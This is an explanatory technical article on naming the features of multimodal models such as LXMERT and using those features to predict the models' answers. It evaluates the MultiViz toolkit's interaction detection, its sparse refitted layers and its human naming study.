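# Naming the Features of Multimodal Models and Using Them to Predict the Models' Answers

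## What are the features, concepts and predictions in question?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in two or more kinds of data, such as a photograph and a typed question, and computes one answer from them. It computes many intermediate numbers along the way. Engineers design the layout of the calculation, but training on millions of examples sets its details, so nobody knows in advance what any particular intermediate number will represent. Interpretability researchers try to find out. One approach is to attach words to individual numbers inside a model ("colour", "sports equipment", "asks about material") and then test whether somebody who understands those numbers can predict the model's answers.

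*MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested both steps, naming features and using them to predict answers, on the same model. It used its own toolkit, which traces an answer back through the model to the input. Most other studies address only one of the two steps.

### From a question to an answer

The model was LXMERT, which answers questions about images by picking from a fixed list of answers. It is easier to follow from end to end than newer vision-language models, which are far larger and write free text. Suppose the image shows a kitchen and the question is "What is the counter made of?" *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) describes the steps the model takes to answer such a question.

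A separate object detector first picks out 36 regions of the image, such as the sink, the counter and perhaps a window. It describes each region's appearance with 2,048 numbers and gives the coordinates of its box. The model splits the question into words and pieces of words, then converts each into a list of numbers that also encodes its place in the sentence.

Two encoders then process the words and the regions separately. An encoder is a stack of layers, and each layer revises each item's numbers using those of the other items, through a calculation called attention. The layer scores how well an item matches each of the others, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in the others' numbers in those proportions. "Made of" can therefore change the numbers for "counter", and the sink can change the numbers for the surface around it.

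The next stage is fusion, in which five further layers pass information between the words and the image regions in both directions. The numbers for "counter" can then take up information from the part of the photograph where the counter is. The model bases its answer on a single list of 768 numbers, which belongs to a special marker that the model places in front of the first word.

A small answering module processes this list further. Its last step is a linear layer, and the numbers that enter that last step make up the penultimate layer. If they are z₁, z₂, … z_d, the model computes a score for every answer on its list:

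score(granite) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

Each answer has its own weights w and constant b, which are fixed once training ends. The model gives the answer with the highest score. If z₅ is 2 for this image and question, and its weight is 1.5 for "granite" and −0.5 for "wood", then z₅ adds 3 to the score of "granite" and subtracts 1 from the score of "wood". For the questions in the MultiViz study, the model chooses from over three thousand answers.

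### Features and their names

A feature is an internal number that a model computes for each input. Its value on a given input is its activation. A feature may be the output of a single neuron, the network's smallest unit, or a weighted mixture of many neurons, such as those that a sparse autoencoder (a small auxiliary network) finds. The features of the penultimate layer, z₁ to z_d above, are called decision-level features. A concept name is the word or phrase that a person or a program uses to describe what a feature responds to.

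Some researchers use "feature" more narrowly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for structures in a model's activations that correspond to a concept. By their demanding standard, the activation must predict the presence of the concept, and changing the activation must change the model's behaviour where the concept is relevant. The broader sense is more useful when we don't yet know whether any concept fits.

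Sometimes no single name fits a feature. A polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated things, such as striped awnings and questions about the time of day, so any one name for it is at best partly right. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) studied the neurons of LLaVA, an open model that writes text about images, and found that some tended towards one concept and others towards several. A network may also use a coherent unit of information for which people have no word, as Barez and colleagues note.

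### Why look just before the answer

Liang and colleagues concentrated on the penultimate layer mostly for convenience. Only one weighted sum remains after that layer, so a person can read off how much each feature added to the score of "granite". Later layers combine a feature from an earlier layer with other features, so no single weight describes its effect on the answer.

Inspecting only the end of a model reveals little about how it handled image and text earlier. When Liang and colleagues went back one layer in LXMERT, they found a neuron that responded to images of sports fields and another that responded to questions about something lying or sitting on something else. Xu and colleagues looked at all 352,256 neurons across the layers of LLaVA and sorted them by whether their strongest activations fell on parts of the image, on words, or on both. The clearest image neurons and text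 neurons were mainly in the early and middle layers, while neurons that responded to both were more common in the late ones. LLaVA differs from LXMERT in design, so the pattern may not carry over exactly. Still, anyone who looks only at the end of such a model will mostly see image and text already mixed.

The penultimate layer is not always readable either. Liang and colleagues found that on yes/no questions, the active decision-level features overlapped too much to visualise reliably. To make the final layer easier to read, they had refitted it so that each answer depends on few features. Because the answer "abstract" is rare, the refitted layer kept no features for it.

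### Three claims about a name

Three separate claims can be made about a feature's name: that people agree on it, that it is true of the feature, and that it helps somebody predict the model's answer. If several people look at the inputs on which a feature is highest and all write "asks about material", that establishes only the first claim. Agreement is the easiest of the three to measure, and it is often used as a substitute for truth. Liang and colleagues, for example, had no correct names to check against, so they used the annotators' agreement and confidence as a proxy for accuracy.

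An invented example shows that one of the claims can be true while another is false. In it, a model answers questions about photographs of homes, and five people each propose names for three of its features.

One feature is highest on three questions, which ask what a counter, a countertop and a wall are made of. All five people write "asks about material". On new inputs, however, the feature is just as high for "What colour is the wall?" and close to zero for "What is the shirt made of?" It responds to large household surfaces. The agreement is perfect and the name is false. The name doesn't help with prediction either, because anyone can see that a question asks about material, and knowing so does not decide between granite and wood. (The three questions imitate the top examples of a real LXMERT feature, for which some participants in the MultiViz study proposed "household objects".)

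Now suppose a feature does respond only to questions about material, but its top examples happen to come from similar kitchens. The five people name it "kitchen", "furniture", "cooking", "what-questions" and "material". "Material" is correct, but only one person chose it, and it is no more useful for picking an answer than it was before.

The remaining feature responds to dark, glossy surfaces and has a large weight for the answer "granite". The five people again propose five different names, including "granite". That name is false, because the lid of a black piano activates the feature just as strongly. But nearly every dark, glossy surface in the test photographs is a granite counter, and the model answers "granite". A person who is told that the "granite" feature is high will therefore predict the answer correctly, as long as the test doesn't include a piano.

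### Predicting an activation and predicting an answer

Researchers use "simulation" for two different tests, one of whether a feature's name is accurate and the other of whether it is useful.

In activation simulation, a program, or sometimes a person, receives only the concept name and predicts the feature's activation on new inputs. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the language model GPT-4o examined the top-activating examples of one LLaVA neuron and named it "concept related to lamps". An image-segmentation program then marked the lamp in another photograph, and the prediction was 1 inside the marked area and 0 elsewhere. The score was the correlation between these predictions and the real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relation. Across 800 neurons of each type, the scores were low, averaging 0.16 for image neurons, 0.24 for text neurons and 0.235 for neurons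 that responded to both. For image neurons, names that GPT-4o derived from randomly chosen examples did almost as well, at 0.14.

In output simulation, a person or program predicts a model's answer from an input and an explanation. The usual definition comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who called the task forward simulation. In their words, quoted in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022), people who see an explanation and an input "must correctly simulate the model's output". In a variant called counterfactual simulation, the person predicts the model's answer after a change to the input. The difference, according to *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), is that the person has already seen the original input, the original answer and the explanation.

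A name that passes one test may fail the other. A name can predict a feature's activations perfectly even if the feature has almost no weight in any answer, and the name "granite" predicted answers well even though it was false.

### What counts as a good prediction

In output simulation, the target is the answer the model gave, even if it is wrong. If the counter is wooden and the model answers "granite", "granite" is the correct prediction. Scoring predictions against the true answer would penalise people who correctly predicted the model's mistakes. *InterroLang* (2023), which evaluates explanations in dialogue form, states that the answer to guess may be a wrong classification. Participants in the MultiViz study likewise had to pick out LXMERT's own answer, right or wrong, from up to four options per question.

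Even with the right target, the explanation may contribute little to a high score. Tan and Bansal report that LXMERT reaches 72.5% accuracy on its main set of questions about images, so a person who ignores the explanation and answers the questions correctly will match the model roughly seven times in ten. A study therefore needs a no-explanation baseline, which measures how well the same people or programs predict the model without the explanation.

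A study by Hase and Bansal shows why prediction accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports that participants in the study predicted a model's outputs with 81.9% accuracy when they had explanations from LIME, a method that scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and 70.7% without any explanation. The explanations can account for only the 11-point difference, and even that gain is uncertain because each figure has a margin of error of seven to nine points. The MultiViz prediction study had no group without explanations, since even its least-informed group saw how much each word and image region had contributed.

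The baseline is at least as necessary when programs stand in for people. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, on test sets where the classifier was wrong half the time. Always giving the correct label would score 0.5. Yet given only the task description and class names, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably both went wrong on the same ambiguous texts. Explanations improved the scores only slightly. The paper recommends testing on a larger share of the errors made by the model being predicted. It also warns of leakage, in which an explanation reveals that model's answer without conveying how the model reached it.

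How well a person can predict a model's answers by guessing depends on the task, and the prediction study in *MultiViz* used three. VQA 2.0 contains about 1.1 million image-question pairs. In its predecessor, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", so *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) matched most questions with two similar images that call for different answers. A model that received only the question still scored 43% on the new version, and a person predicting a model's answers can use the same regularities. In MM-IMDb, introduced in *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion* (Arevalo, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues, 2017), the task is to identify the genres of 25,959 films from the poster and a plot summary. The films have 2.48 genres each on average, but *MultiViz* used only the genre that its model rated most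 probable. *Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild* (Bagher Zadeh, Liang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CMU-MOSEI, where the task is to judge the sentiment of people speaking on video from their words, facial expressions and tone of voice. *MultiViz* reduced the answers to negative and positive, so random guesses would match the model's answers about half the time.

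## How is a decision-level feature traced to inputs and answers?

Tracing a decision-level feature means finding which words and image regions activate it and which answers' scores it raises or lowers. The MultiViz toolkit of Liang and colleagues does both for one input at a time. For a photograph of a kitchen, the question "What is the counter made of?" and the answer "granite", the toolkit would show the words and regions that contributed to the answer and the five features with the largest weights for it. It would also show what activates each of those features in this photograph and in other photographs and questions.

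### From the answer back to the input

MultiViz first scores how much each word and image region contributes to the answer, one modality at a time. Users can choose among several existing attribution methods. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the score of "granite" changes when the numbers representing a word or region change slightly. LIME hides random subsets of the words or regions, records how the score changes, and fits a linear formula to the results. The coefficient of each word or region in that formula is its attribution. If hiding the counter usually lowers the score of "granite" a lot, the counter gets a large coefficient.

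The toolkit then looks for cross-modal interactions, such as a link between the word "counter" and the counter in the photograph.

Researchers can repeat both steps with a feature in place of the answer, since an attribution method works on any number the model computes from the input. Liang and colleagues call this local analysis. It might show that the words "made of" and the surface of the counter raised z₅ for this question.

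Global analysis looks at the same feature on other inputs. The toolkit runs the model on a large sample (20,000 inputs in the published code example), finds the few on which z₅ is highest, and computes attributions for those too. For questions about images, participants in the prediction study saw three of these examples per feature. People rely heavily on them when naming a feature, because a single image of a kitchen contains too many things that might have activated it.

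The last step displays the weights that connect the features to the answer. These weights come from a refitted layer, not from LXMERT itself. The layer's construction and accuracy are explained below.

### Interactions between image and text

Scoring each modality separately goes wrong when an effect depends on both. Suppose the score of an answer is

f = 2a + 3b + 4ab

where a is 1 if the question contains the word "counter" and b is 1 if the photograph shows a counter, and each is otherwise 0. With both present, the score is 9. Without the word it falls to 3, a loss of 6, and without the counter it falls to 2, a loss of 7. The two losses add up to 13, which is more than the whole score, because each of them includes the 4 that comes from having word and counter together.

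Statisticians call the term 4ab a non-additive interaction. A function f has such an interaction between x₁ and x₂ if it does not equal any sum of the form g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂). Equivalently, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. Here, adding the word raises the score by 2 when there is no counter in the photograph and by 6 when there is one. These effects differ by 4, so the function is not additive.

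If a and b can vary continuously, calculus gives the same number. The derivative of f with respect to a is 2 + 4b, and the derivative of that with respect to b is 4. The separate terms 2a and 3b have disappeared and only the interaction is left. Liang and colleagues use this mixed second derivative as their criterion: f has an interaction if

E[(∂²f / ∂x₁∂x₂)²] > 0

where E stands for the average over inputs. Squaring stops positive and negative values from cancelling.

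In practice the toolkit skips the average and works on one input. The user picks a word. The toolkit differentiates the answer's score with respect to each of the numbers that represent the word, adds up these derivatives, and differentiates the total with respect to every pixel or region. It then highlights the regions with the largest results. For LXMERT, the regions have to be the object detector's boxes, since derivatives cannot pass back through the detector to the pixels. Adding up the derivatives first is a shortcut that can miss interactions. If a region interacts positively with one of the word's numbers and equally negatively with another, the two cancel and the region is not highlighted.

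MultiViz also includes two older methods that use averages instead of derivatives. EMAP takes the score for a given question and image, subtracts the average score for that question over all images and the average score for that image over all questions, and adds back the overall average. The result is the interaction between question and image. DIME separates the interaction from the rest of the score in the same way for a single input, then runs an attribution method on each part. It may have to run the model up to 10,000 times, whereas the mixed derivative takes two or three seconds.

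In the prediction study, Liang and colleagues used DIME for the questions about images and the mixed derivative only for film genres and sentiment. Weaknesses of the mixed derivative are therefore no reason to doubt that study's LXMERT results.

### When the second derivative misses an interaction

If f is a sum of separate parts, its mixed derivative is zero, so a non-zero value proves an interaction. A zero value does not rule one out, so Liang and colleagues are only half right when they say that second derivatives are "necessary and sufficient to recover cross-modal interactions".

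ReLU, one of the most common components of neural networks, is a counterexample. It returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If a and b are each either −1 or 1, ReLU(a + b) is 2 when both are 1 and zero in the other three cases. Raising a from −1 to 1 therefore adds 2 if b is 1 and nothing if b is −1, so the function is not additive.

The mixed derivative is zero wherever a + b is positive, because the function equals a + b there, and wherever a + b is negative, because the function is constant there. The derivative fails to exist only on the line a + b = 0, which has no area and so contributes nothing to an average over continuously varying inputs. The criterion therefore gives exactly zero even though the function has an obvious interaction between a and b.

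Liang and colleagues reason that an interaction term must have a non-zero second derivative because it is neither constant nor dependent on one modality alone. This holds for functions whose slope changes smoothly, but a ReLU's slope changes only at a kink, where the derivative is undefined.

The criterion comes from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008), which states it more carefully. The paper defines an interaction by differences, as in the example with the word and the counter, and uses the mixed derivative to express this for numeric variables. Its own models were sums of linear terms and yes/no rules, for which the mixed derivative is also zero almost everywhere. To measure interactions in them, Friedman and Popescu compared the model's average response to a pair of variables with the sum of its average responses to each one. EMAP makes a similar comparison,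 and it does detect the interaction in ReLU(a + b). If the four combinations of −1 and 1 are equally common, the interaction part at a = b = 1 is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5.

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek and colleagues, 2020) had already pointed out, before MultiViz appeared, that earlier methods based on second derivatives "fail to detect any interaction in ReLU-based networks". Its method replaces each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth function of nearly the same shape. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) adds that in a ReLU network the problem affects every internal neuron as well as the raw answer scores. It does not affect probabilities that the network computes from those scores with softmax, because softmax is smooth.

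Smoothing brings back a non-zero derivative, but its size depends on the amount of smoothing. In SoftPlus, a higher value of the setting β makes the bend sharper. Neither β = 1 nor β = 10 is the correct setting, but they give different mixed derivatives for SoftPlus(a + b). At a + b = 0, the derivative is 0.25 for β = 1 and 2.5 for β = 10. At a + b = 1, β = 1 gives the larger derivative, about 0.2, compared with less than 0.001 for β = 10.

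Torop and colleagues prefer to smooth the output of the whole network by averaging it over small random changes to the input. They tested this on a small network that had memorised a function with a different interaction strength in each quarter of the plane (5, 3, 12 and −10, with an average of 2.5). At the point where the quarters meet, their estimate stayed close to 2.5 at all but the smallest amounts of smoothing, while the SoftPlus estimate reached 2.5 only in a narrow range of β. There is still no standard remedy. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for finding interactions in image classifiers, uses a different smooth substitute for ReLU because it gave less noisy explanations.

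Multimodal models that use attention, such as LXMERT, will generally have non-zero mixed derivatives, because attention multiplies numbers from one item by weights that depend on others. If a model combines attention with ReLU, the derivatives capture the smooth parts of its function but miss what happens at the kinks, so a zero can be misleading. Liang and colleagues found that all second derivatives were zero in a model that predicts hospital patients' outcomes from hourly measurements and fixed background data, and they concluded that its cross-modal interactions were negligible. They may be right, since the model processes the two kinds of data separately until a late stage, but a network built from ReLU layers would give the same zeros however strongly it combined the data.

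### Does the method highlight the right object?

Liang and colleagues checked the mixed derivative on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, in which the position of every object is known. One question is about the colour of the object that has the same shape as "the large brown matte thing". They picked 52 phrases that each refer to a single object, computed the mixed derivative between each phrase and every pixel, and ranked the objects' bounding boxes by the average size of the derivative inside them.

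They did this for two models, MDETR and an older design called CNN+LSTM+SA. MDETR answers 99.5% of CLEVR questions correctly. The top box was the right one for 55.8% of its phrases, and one of the top two was right for 80.7%. CNN+LSTM+SA answers 68.5% of the questions correctly, and its figures were 21.2% and 32.7%.

The result for MDETR is good evidence that the method detects real connections between phrases and objects. MDETR is nearly perfect, so it presumably connects "the large brown matte thing" with the right object, and the method found this connection in 42 of 52 cases. The result for the weaker model, CNN+LSTM+SA, is harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues take it to mean that the model often fails to connect phrase and object, which fits its lower accuracy, but the method may equally have failed on a model of a different design. They also give no figure for chance. In a scene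 with six objects, two boxes picked at random would include the right one a third of the time, about as often as the method did for CNN+LSTM+SA.

Another problem is that they differentiated the sum of all possible answers' scores. Suppose a phrase and an object together raise the score of "red" by 3 and lower the score of "blue" by 3. This interaction could decide the answer, but it leaves the sum unchanged. Differentiating the score of the chosen answer, or its lead over the runner-up, would avoid the problem.

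The results were much weaker on real photographs. Flickr-30K contains photographs with captions, and annotators have drawn boxes around the things the captions mention. Liang and colleagues used 20 of these photographs and took 8 to 15 phrases from each one's captions. The mixed derivative recovered the right objects 44% of the time for the model ViLT and 35% for CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a caption fits an image, compared with 34% for random matching. They report that CLIP's derivatives were scattered over the image.

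Either CLIP doesn't connect words with regions, or the method fails to show that it does. Later work points to the method. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from CLIP's design. CLIP turns the image into one list of numbers, g₁, g₂, and so on, and the caption into another, h₁, h₂, and so on. It multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the products (after scaling, in the usual version). The mixed derivative of the match score with respect to a region a and a word b is then

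Σₖ (∂gₖ/∂a)(∂hₖ/∂b)

This is a sum of products of first derivatives, which ReLU does not force to zero. The kinks therefore cannot explain CLIP's poor result.

Moeller and colleagues change where they measure the derivatives. They average each derivative over 50 steps between a blank input (a black image, or a caption of padding) and the real input, then multiply the average by the difference between the two inputs. The result estimates how much a word and a region together contribute to the match score. The derivative at the real input alone shows only how the score would respond to tiny changes.

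With this method, the region of a CLIP model from OpenAI with the highest attribution lay inside the right box in 72.1% of about 8,000 cases from Flickr-30K. A simpler gradient method, Interaction-CAM, reached 51.4% on the same model. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 35% in the MultiViz study, because Moeller and colleagues used only objects that appear once in the image and are larger than one image patch, and they counted the single highest patch instead of averaging over boxes. The 20-point gap between the two methods shows how much the choice of method affects whether CLIP seems to connect words with regions. The training data also matter, since the first method reached only 52.0% on a version of CLIP trained on a different collection of images.

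An attribution method can agree with human boxes without being faithful to the model. Moeller and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting image patches in order of attribution and measuring how fast the match score fell. On another set of captioned photographs, COCO, Interaction-CAM put its top patch in the right box 54.6% of the time, but deleting patches in its order lowered the OpenAI model's match score no faster than deleting them at random. Deleting them in the order given by Moeller and colleagues' own method lowered the score faster than random deletion. Liang and colleagues did no deletion test on CLEVR or Flickr-30K, so their figures measure only whether the highlights fall where people expect.

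### The randomisation checks

A highlight can look sensible even if it doesn't depend on anything the model has learned. An edge detector, for example, outlines the objects in any photograph without using a model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two tests to detect such methods. In the model check, researchers replace the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and compare the explanations before and after. In the data check, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes it, they retrain the same model on the same inputs with shuffled labels. If the explanations hardly change in either case, they cannot be showing what the model learned from the data. According to the same review, some established methods failed, including guided backpropagation.

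Liang and colleagues state that MultiViz passes both checks, but they carried out neither. For the data check, they note that the toolkit's visualisations differ between inputs and between labels. An edge detector's output would also differ between inputs, because a kitchen and a street have different outlines. For the model check, they note that results differed between two models on CLEVR and between two models on Flickr-30K. Those models differ in design as well as in learned weights, so a method that responded only to the design could produce the same differences. It is not known whether MultiViz would pass the actual checks, and some of its attribution methods might pass while others fail.

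Passing the model check is not conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. The study also trained two models on the same images, one to recognise a shape and one to recognise a digit, and tested whether each explanation highlighted the relevant object. This is more informative than comparing trained and random weights, since it is clear in advance what a good explanation should show. For a multimodal model, one could train two copies on the same photographs, one with questions about the counter and one with questions about the floor.

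### The weights from features to answers

LXMERT's last step is already a weighted sum, so its weights are there to be read. The difficulty is that the layer is dense: nearly every feature has some weight for every answer, and nobody can inspect hundreds of small contributions to "granite". Liang and colleagues therefore fitted a new layer with a method from Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. The rest of the model stays as it was. For each answer, the method looks for the weights β that minimise

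(1/2N) ‖Zβ − y‖² + λ₁ Σ|βⱼ| + λ₂ Σβⱼ²

Here Z is a table with the activations of all features on N training inputs, and y holds the correct outputs. The first term measures the error of the weighted sum. The other two are penalties on the weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their strength. Statisticians call the combination an elastic net. (This is the version for predicting a number. For classification, Wong and colleagues replace the squared error with one suited to classes and keep the penalties.)

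The penalty on absolute values removes features, and the penalty on squares shrinks the weights that remain. After each step that reduces the error, Wong and colleagues' solver moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero, and then divides the result by a fixed number. If the amount is 0.3 and the divisor is 1.5, a weight of 1.8 becomes 1.0, a weight of −0.9 becomes −0.4, and a weight of 0.2 becomes exactly 0. The subtraction produces the zeros, since division alone would only make the weights smaller.

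Because of the squared penalty, the elastic net also tends to keep two near-duplicate features instead of arbitrarily dropping one. The absolute penalty is the same whether one feature has a weight of 1 and the other 0, or each has 0.5, but the sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

To choose how strong the penalties should be, Wong and colleagues fit a series of layers, starting with penalties so strong that all weights are zero and weakening the penalties step by step. They then take the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data is within 5% of the best.

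Suppose the refitted layer uses three features to decide between "granite" and "wood". The activations and weights below are invented.

| Feature | Activation | Weight for "granite" | Adds to "granite" | Weight for "wood" | Adds to "wood" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark, glossy surface | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| asks about material | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| visible grain | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
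| constant | | | −1.0 | | −0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **2.5** | | **0.3** |

"Granite" scores 2.2 higher than "wood". The feature for questions about material adds 0.8 to both scores, so it helps rule out answers such as "yes" or "blue" but doesn't affect the choice between these two. A display of the weights for "granite" alone would still rank this feature second in importance.

A feature's contribution to an answer is its weight times its activation, but MultiViz ranks features by weight alone. The weights for "granite" are fixed while activations vary by input, so the toolkit selects the same five features whenever the model answers "granite", even if one of them is close to zero for that particular kitchen. Ranking by weight times activation would select the features that contributed most to each answer.

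### What sparsity costs and what it gains

Wong and colleagues refitted the last layers of several image and text classifiers to be sparse, so that each class used fewer features. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the original layer used 2,048 features for every class. The sparse layers used only 20 to 30 per class, and accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%. Accuracy fell more on Places-10, a set of ten kinds of scene, from 83.30% to 77.40%. The sparse layer did better than the original at detecting insults in online comments, with 77.14% against 72.72%.

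Wong and colleagues tested the seemingly simpler option of keeping the original layer and looking only at its largest weights. They measured accuracy using only the top features of each layer (ten for images, five for text), and again using only the rest.

| Task | Original: all | Original: top only | Original: rest only | Sparse: all | Sparse: top only | Sparse: rest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
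| ImageNet | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| Places-10 | 83.30% | 83.60% | 81.20% | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |
| SST | 91.51% | 53.10% | 91.28% | 90.37% | 90.37% | 50.92% |
| Severe toxicity | 71.53% | 50.00% | 50.14% | 67.57% | 50.00% | 50.00% |

In SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, sentences are classified as positive or negative, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The five features with the largest weights in the original dense layer reach only 53.10% on their own, and the layer is almost as accurate without them. They are therefore a poor guide to how the classifier judges sentiment. One of the top three features for positive sentiment responded to negative words. In a dense layer, many small weights can together outweigh a few large ones, and large weights on overlapping features can partly cancel. In the sparse layer for SST, the classification depends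 entirely on the top five features.

The other rows show that this is not a general rule. On Places-10, the top ten features of the original layer were sufficient, although the remaining features did almost as well without them. On severe toxicity, a task of detecting very abusive comments, even the sparse layer fell to the level of guessing with only five features. MultiViz displays five features per answer, so users have to check whether five are enough for each model and task.

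Participants who saw a few of a layer's features could also predict the classifier's choices much better if the layer was sparse.

### Which model do the sparse weights explain?

Wong and colleagues replace the original layer with the sparse one and use the resulting classifier, so the weights they display are the ones that classifier uses. Liang and colleagues keep LXMERT and treat the sparse layer as an approximation of how it reaches its answers. This is a stronger claim, and similar accuracy is not enough to support it.

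This is because the refitted layer learns from the correct answers in the dataset, not from the original model's answers. Two layers can be about equally accurate and still make different mistakes. On ImageNet, where their accuracies are 74.03% and 72.24%, the two layers could agree on anywhere from 46% to 98% of the images. The true figure is probably towards the upper end because they share all earlier layers of the network, but the accuracies alone are not enough to confirm this.

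In one experiment, Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to toxic comments that a sparse classifier had correctly recognised. The sparse classifier then judged 74.4% of them harmless and the original classifier 62.2%, so the two disagreed on at least 12% of the altered comments. The original classifier shared the weakness found from the sparse weights, but to a lesser extent.

When LXMERT and the refitted layer disagree, the displayed weights can mislead a person trying to predict LXMERT's answers. If LXMERT answers "wood" and the refitted layer would have answered "granite", the weights come from the calculation that leads to "granite". The published description of MultiViz could cause some confusion here, because the answer to be explained comes from the refitted layer in the pseudocode but from LXMERT in the code example. Rare answers are an extreme case. The refitted layer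 kept no features for "abstract", so the five displayed for that answer are a random selection, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge.

The agreement is easy to measure. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) did so for language models after replacing one internal layer with a sparse substitute. It gave the original and altered models the first four words of each of 512 texts, let both continue for 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and counted how many continuations were identical up to each token. For a refitted decision layer, counting how often it gives the original model's answer on new inputs would be enough. Inputs that the original model gets wrong need a separate count, because fitting to the correct answers pushes the new layer away from those mistakes. Fitting it to the original model's answers instead would avoid this.

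## How often do people give a feature the same name?

The MultiViz toolkit finds inputs that activate a feature and highlights words and regions in them, but a person still has to name the feature. In the MultiViz study, five people who saw all of the toolkit's output gave the same name to seven of twelve features. Five others, who saw only one example of each feature, agreed only slightly more often than chance.

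### The naming study

Liang and colleagues recruited 15 unpaid volunteers from outside their own research groups. All of them had a science or engineering degree or were studying for one, and all knew the basics of machine learning. Each volunteer saw the same 13 decision-level features of LXMERT. An instructor explained the display and went through the first feature with them. They named the other 12 alone, in their own words, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in each name. (The paper's main text speaks of 20 datapoints per setting, but its appendix counts 180 names, which fits 15 people and 12 features.)

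The volunteers formed three groups of five. The first group saw one randomly chosen example per feature, with LIME highlighting the words and image regions that mattered most to the feature. The second group also saw, without highlights, the three examples where the feature was highest and the three where it was lowest. The third group saw the same examples as the second, all with highlights.

People rarely choose exactly the same words, so Liang and colleagues sorted the 180 names by hand into 29 concepts. For example, they put "things to wear", "t-shirts" and "clothes" under "clothes". They then measured the agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if people agree no more often than they would by chance.

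| What the group saw | Agreement (alpha) | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One example, with highlights | 0.18 | 1.74 |
| Highest and lowest examples as well, without highlights | 0.60 | 3.67 |
| The same examples, all with highlights | 0.69 | 4.50 |

Most of the gain in agreement came from the additional examples. But the first group was at a particular disadvantage, because a feature may be barely active on a randomly chosen input, in which case the photograph and question contain little that could help anyone identify it.

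### From "brushing teeth" to "material"

Liang and colleagues describe how people in all three groups named one feature. The five people in the first group gave five different answers: "mirror", "brushing teeth", "bathroom", "material" and "none". Each of the four concepts was present in the photograph or the question, and one example gives no reason to prefer any of them.

In the second group, three people wrote that the feature was about asking for a material, and two wrote "household objects" or "household components". Nobody mentioned teeth or bathrooms any more, presumably because those names did not fit the other examples. Both remaining names fit, because the questions asked what a counter, a countertop and a wall were made of, and all three are parts of a house.

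In the third group, all five people wrote "asking about material". Liang and colleagues attribute this agreement to the highlights, which fell on words like "counter", "countertop" and "wall" and on the matching parts of the photographs. These highlights are evidence against the name "what-questions", since a feature for such questions should depend on the word "what". But they don't seem to count against "household objects", which include counters and walls. Highlights on "made of" would have been better evidence for "material".

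Luck could also have played a part. If each person has a 60% chance of writing "material", the rate in the second group, five people will all write it about 8% of the time.

Highlights can show which of two names fits a feature when the names refer to different parts of the image. For another feature, the top examples were outdoor photographs of people with sports equipment, and the highlights fell on the person holding the equipment. Liang and colleagues point out that if the highlights had fallen on the ground, the right conclusion would have been "outdoor ground".

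### How Krippendorff's alpha works

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines the measure as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect by chance. When everyone names every feature, and two names either match or don't, both are easy to count. Dₒ is the share of differing pairs among names for the same feature. Dₑ is the share of differing pairs among all the names in the table, whichever feature they belong to.

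In this invented example, three people name four features:

| Feature | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | clothes | t-shirts | things to wear | 3 of 3 |
| B | colours | colours | colours | 0 of 3 |
| C | kitchen | bathroom | kitchen | 2 of 3 |
| D | food | pizza | plate | 3 of 3 |

Eight of the 12 pairs differ, so Dₒ is 8/12, or 0.67. The 12 names together form 66 pairs. Four of these match (three pairs of "colours" and one of "kitchen"), so Dₑ is 62/66, or 0.94. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/0.94 = 0.29.

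Dividing by Dₑ corrects for agreement expected by chance. If people called almost every feature "object", most pairs would match even if nobody had looked at the examples. Dₑ would then be small, so a few mismatches would be enough to lower alpha. *What is the ground truth?* (2021), a study of how people tag sound recordings, prefers alpha to a plain percentage of matches for this reason and because it can handle more than two annotators and missing answers.

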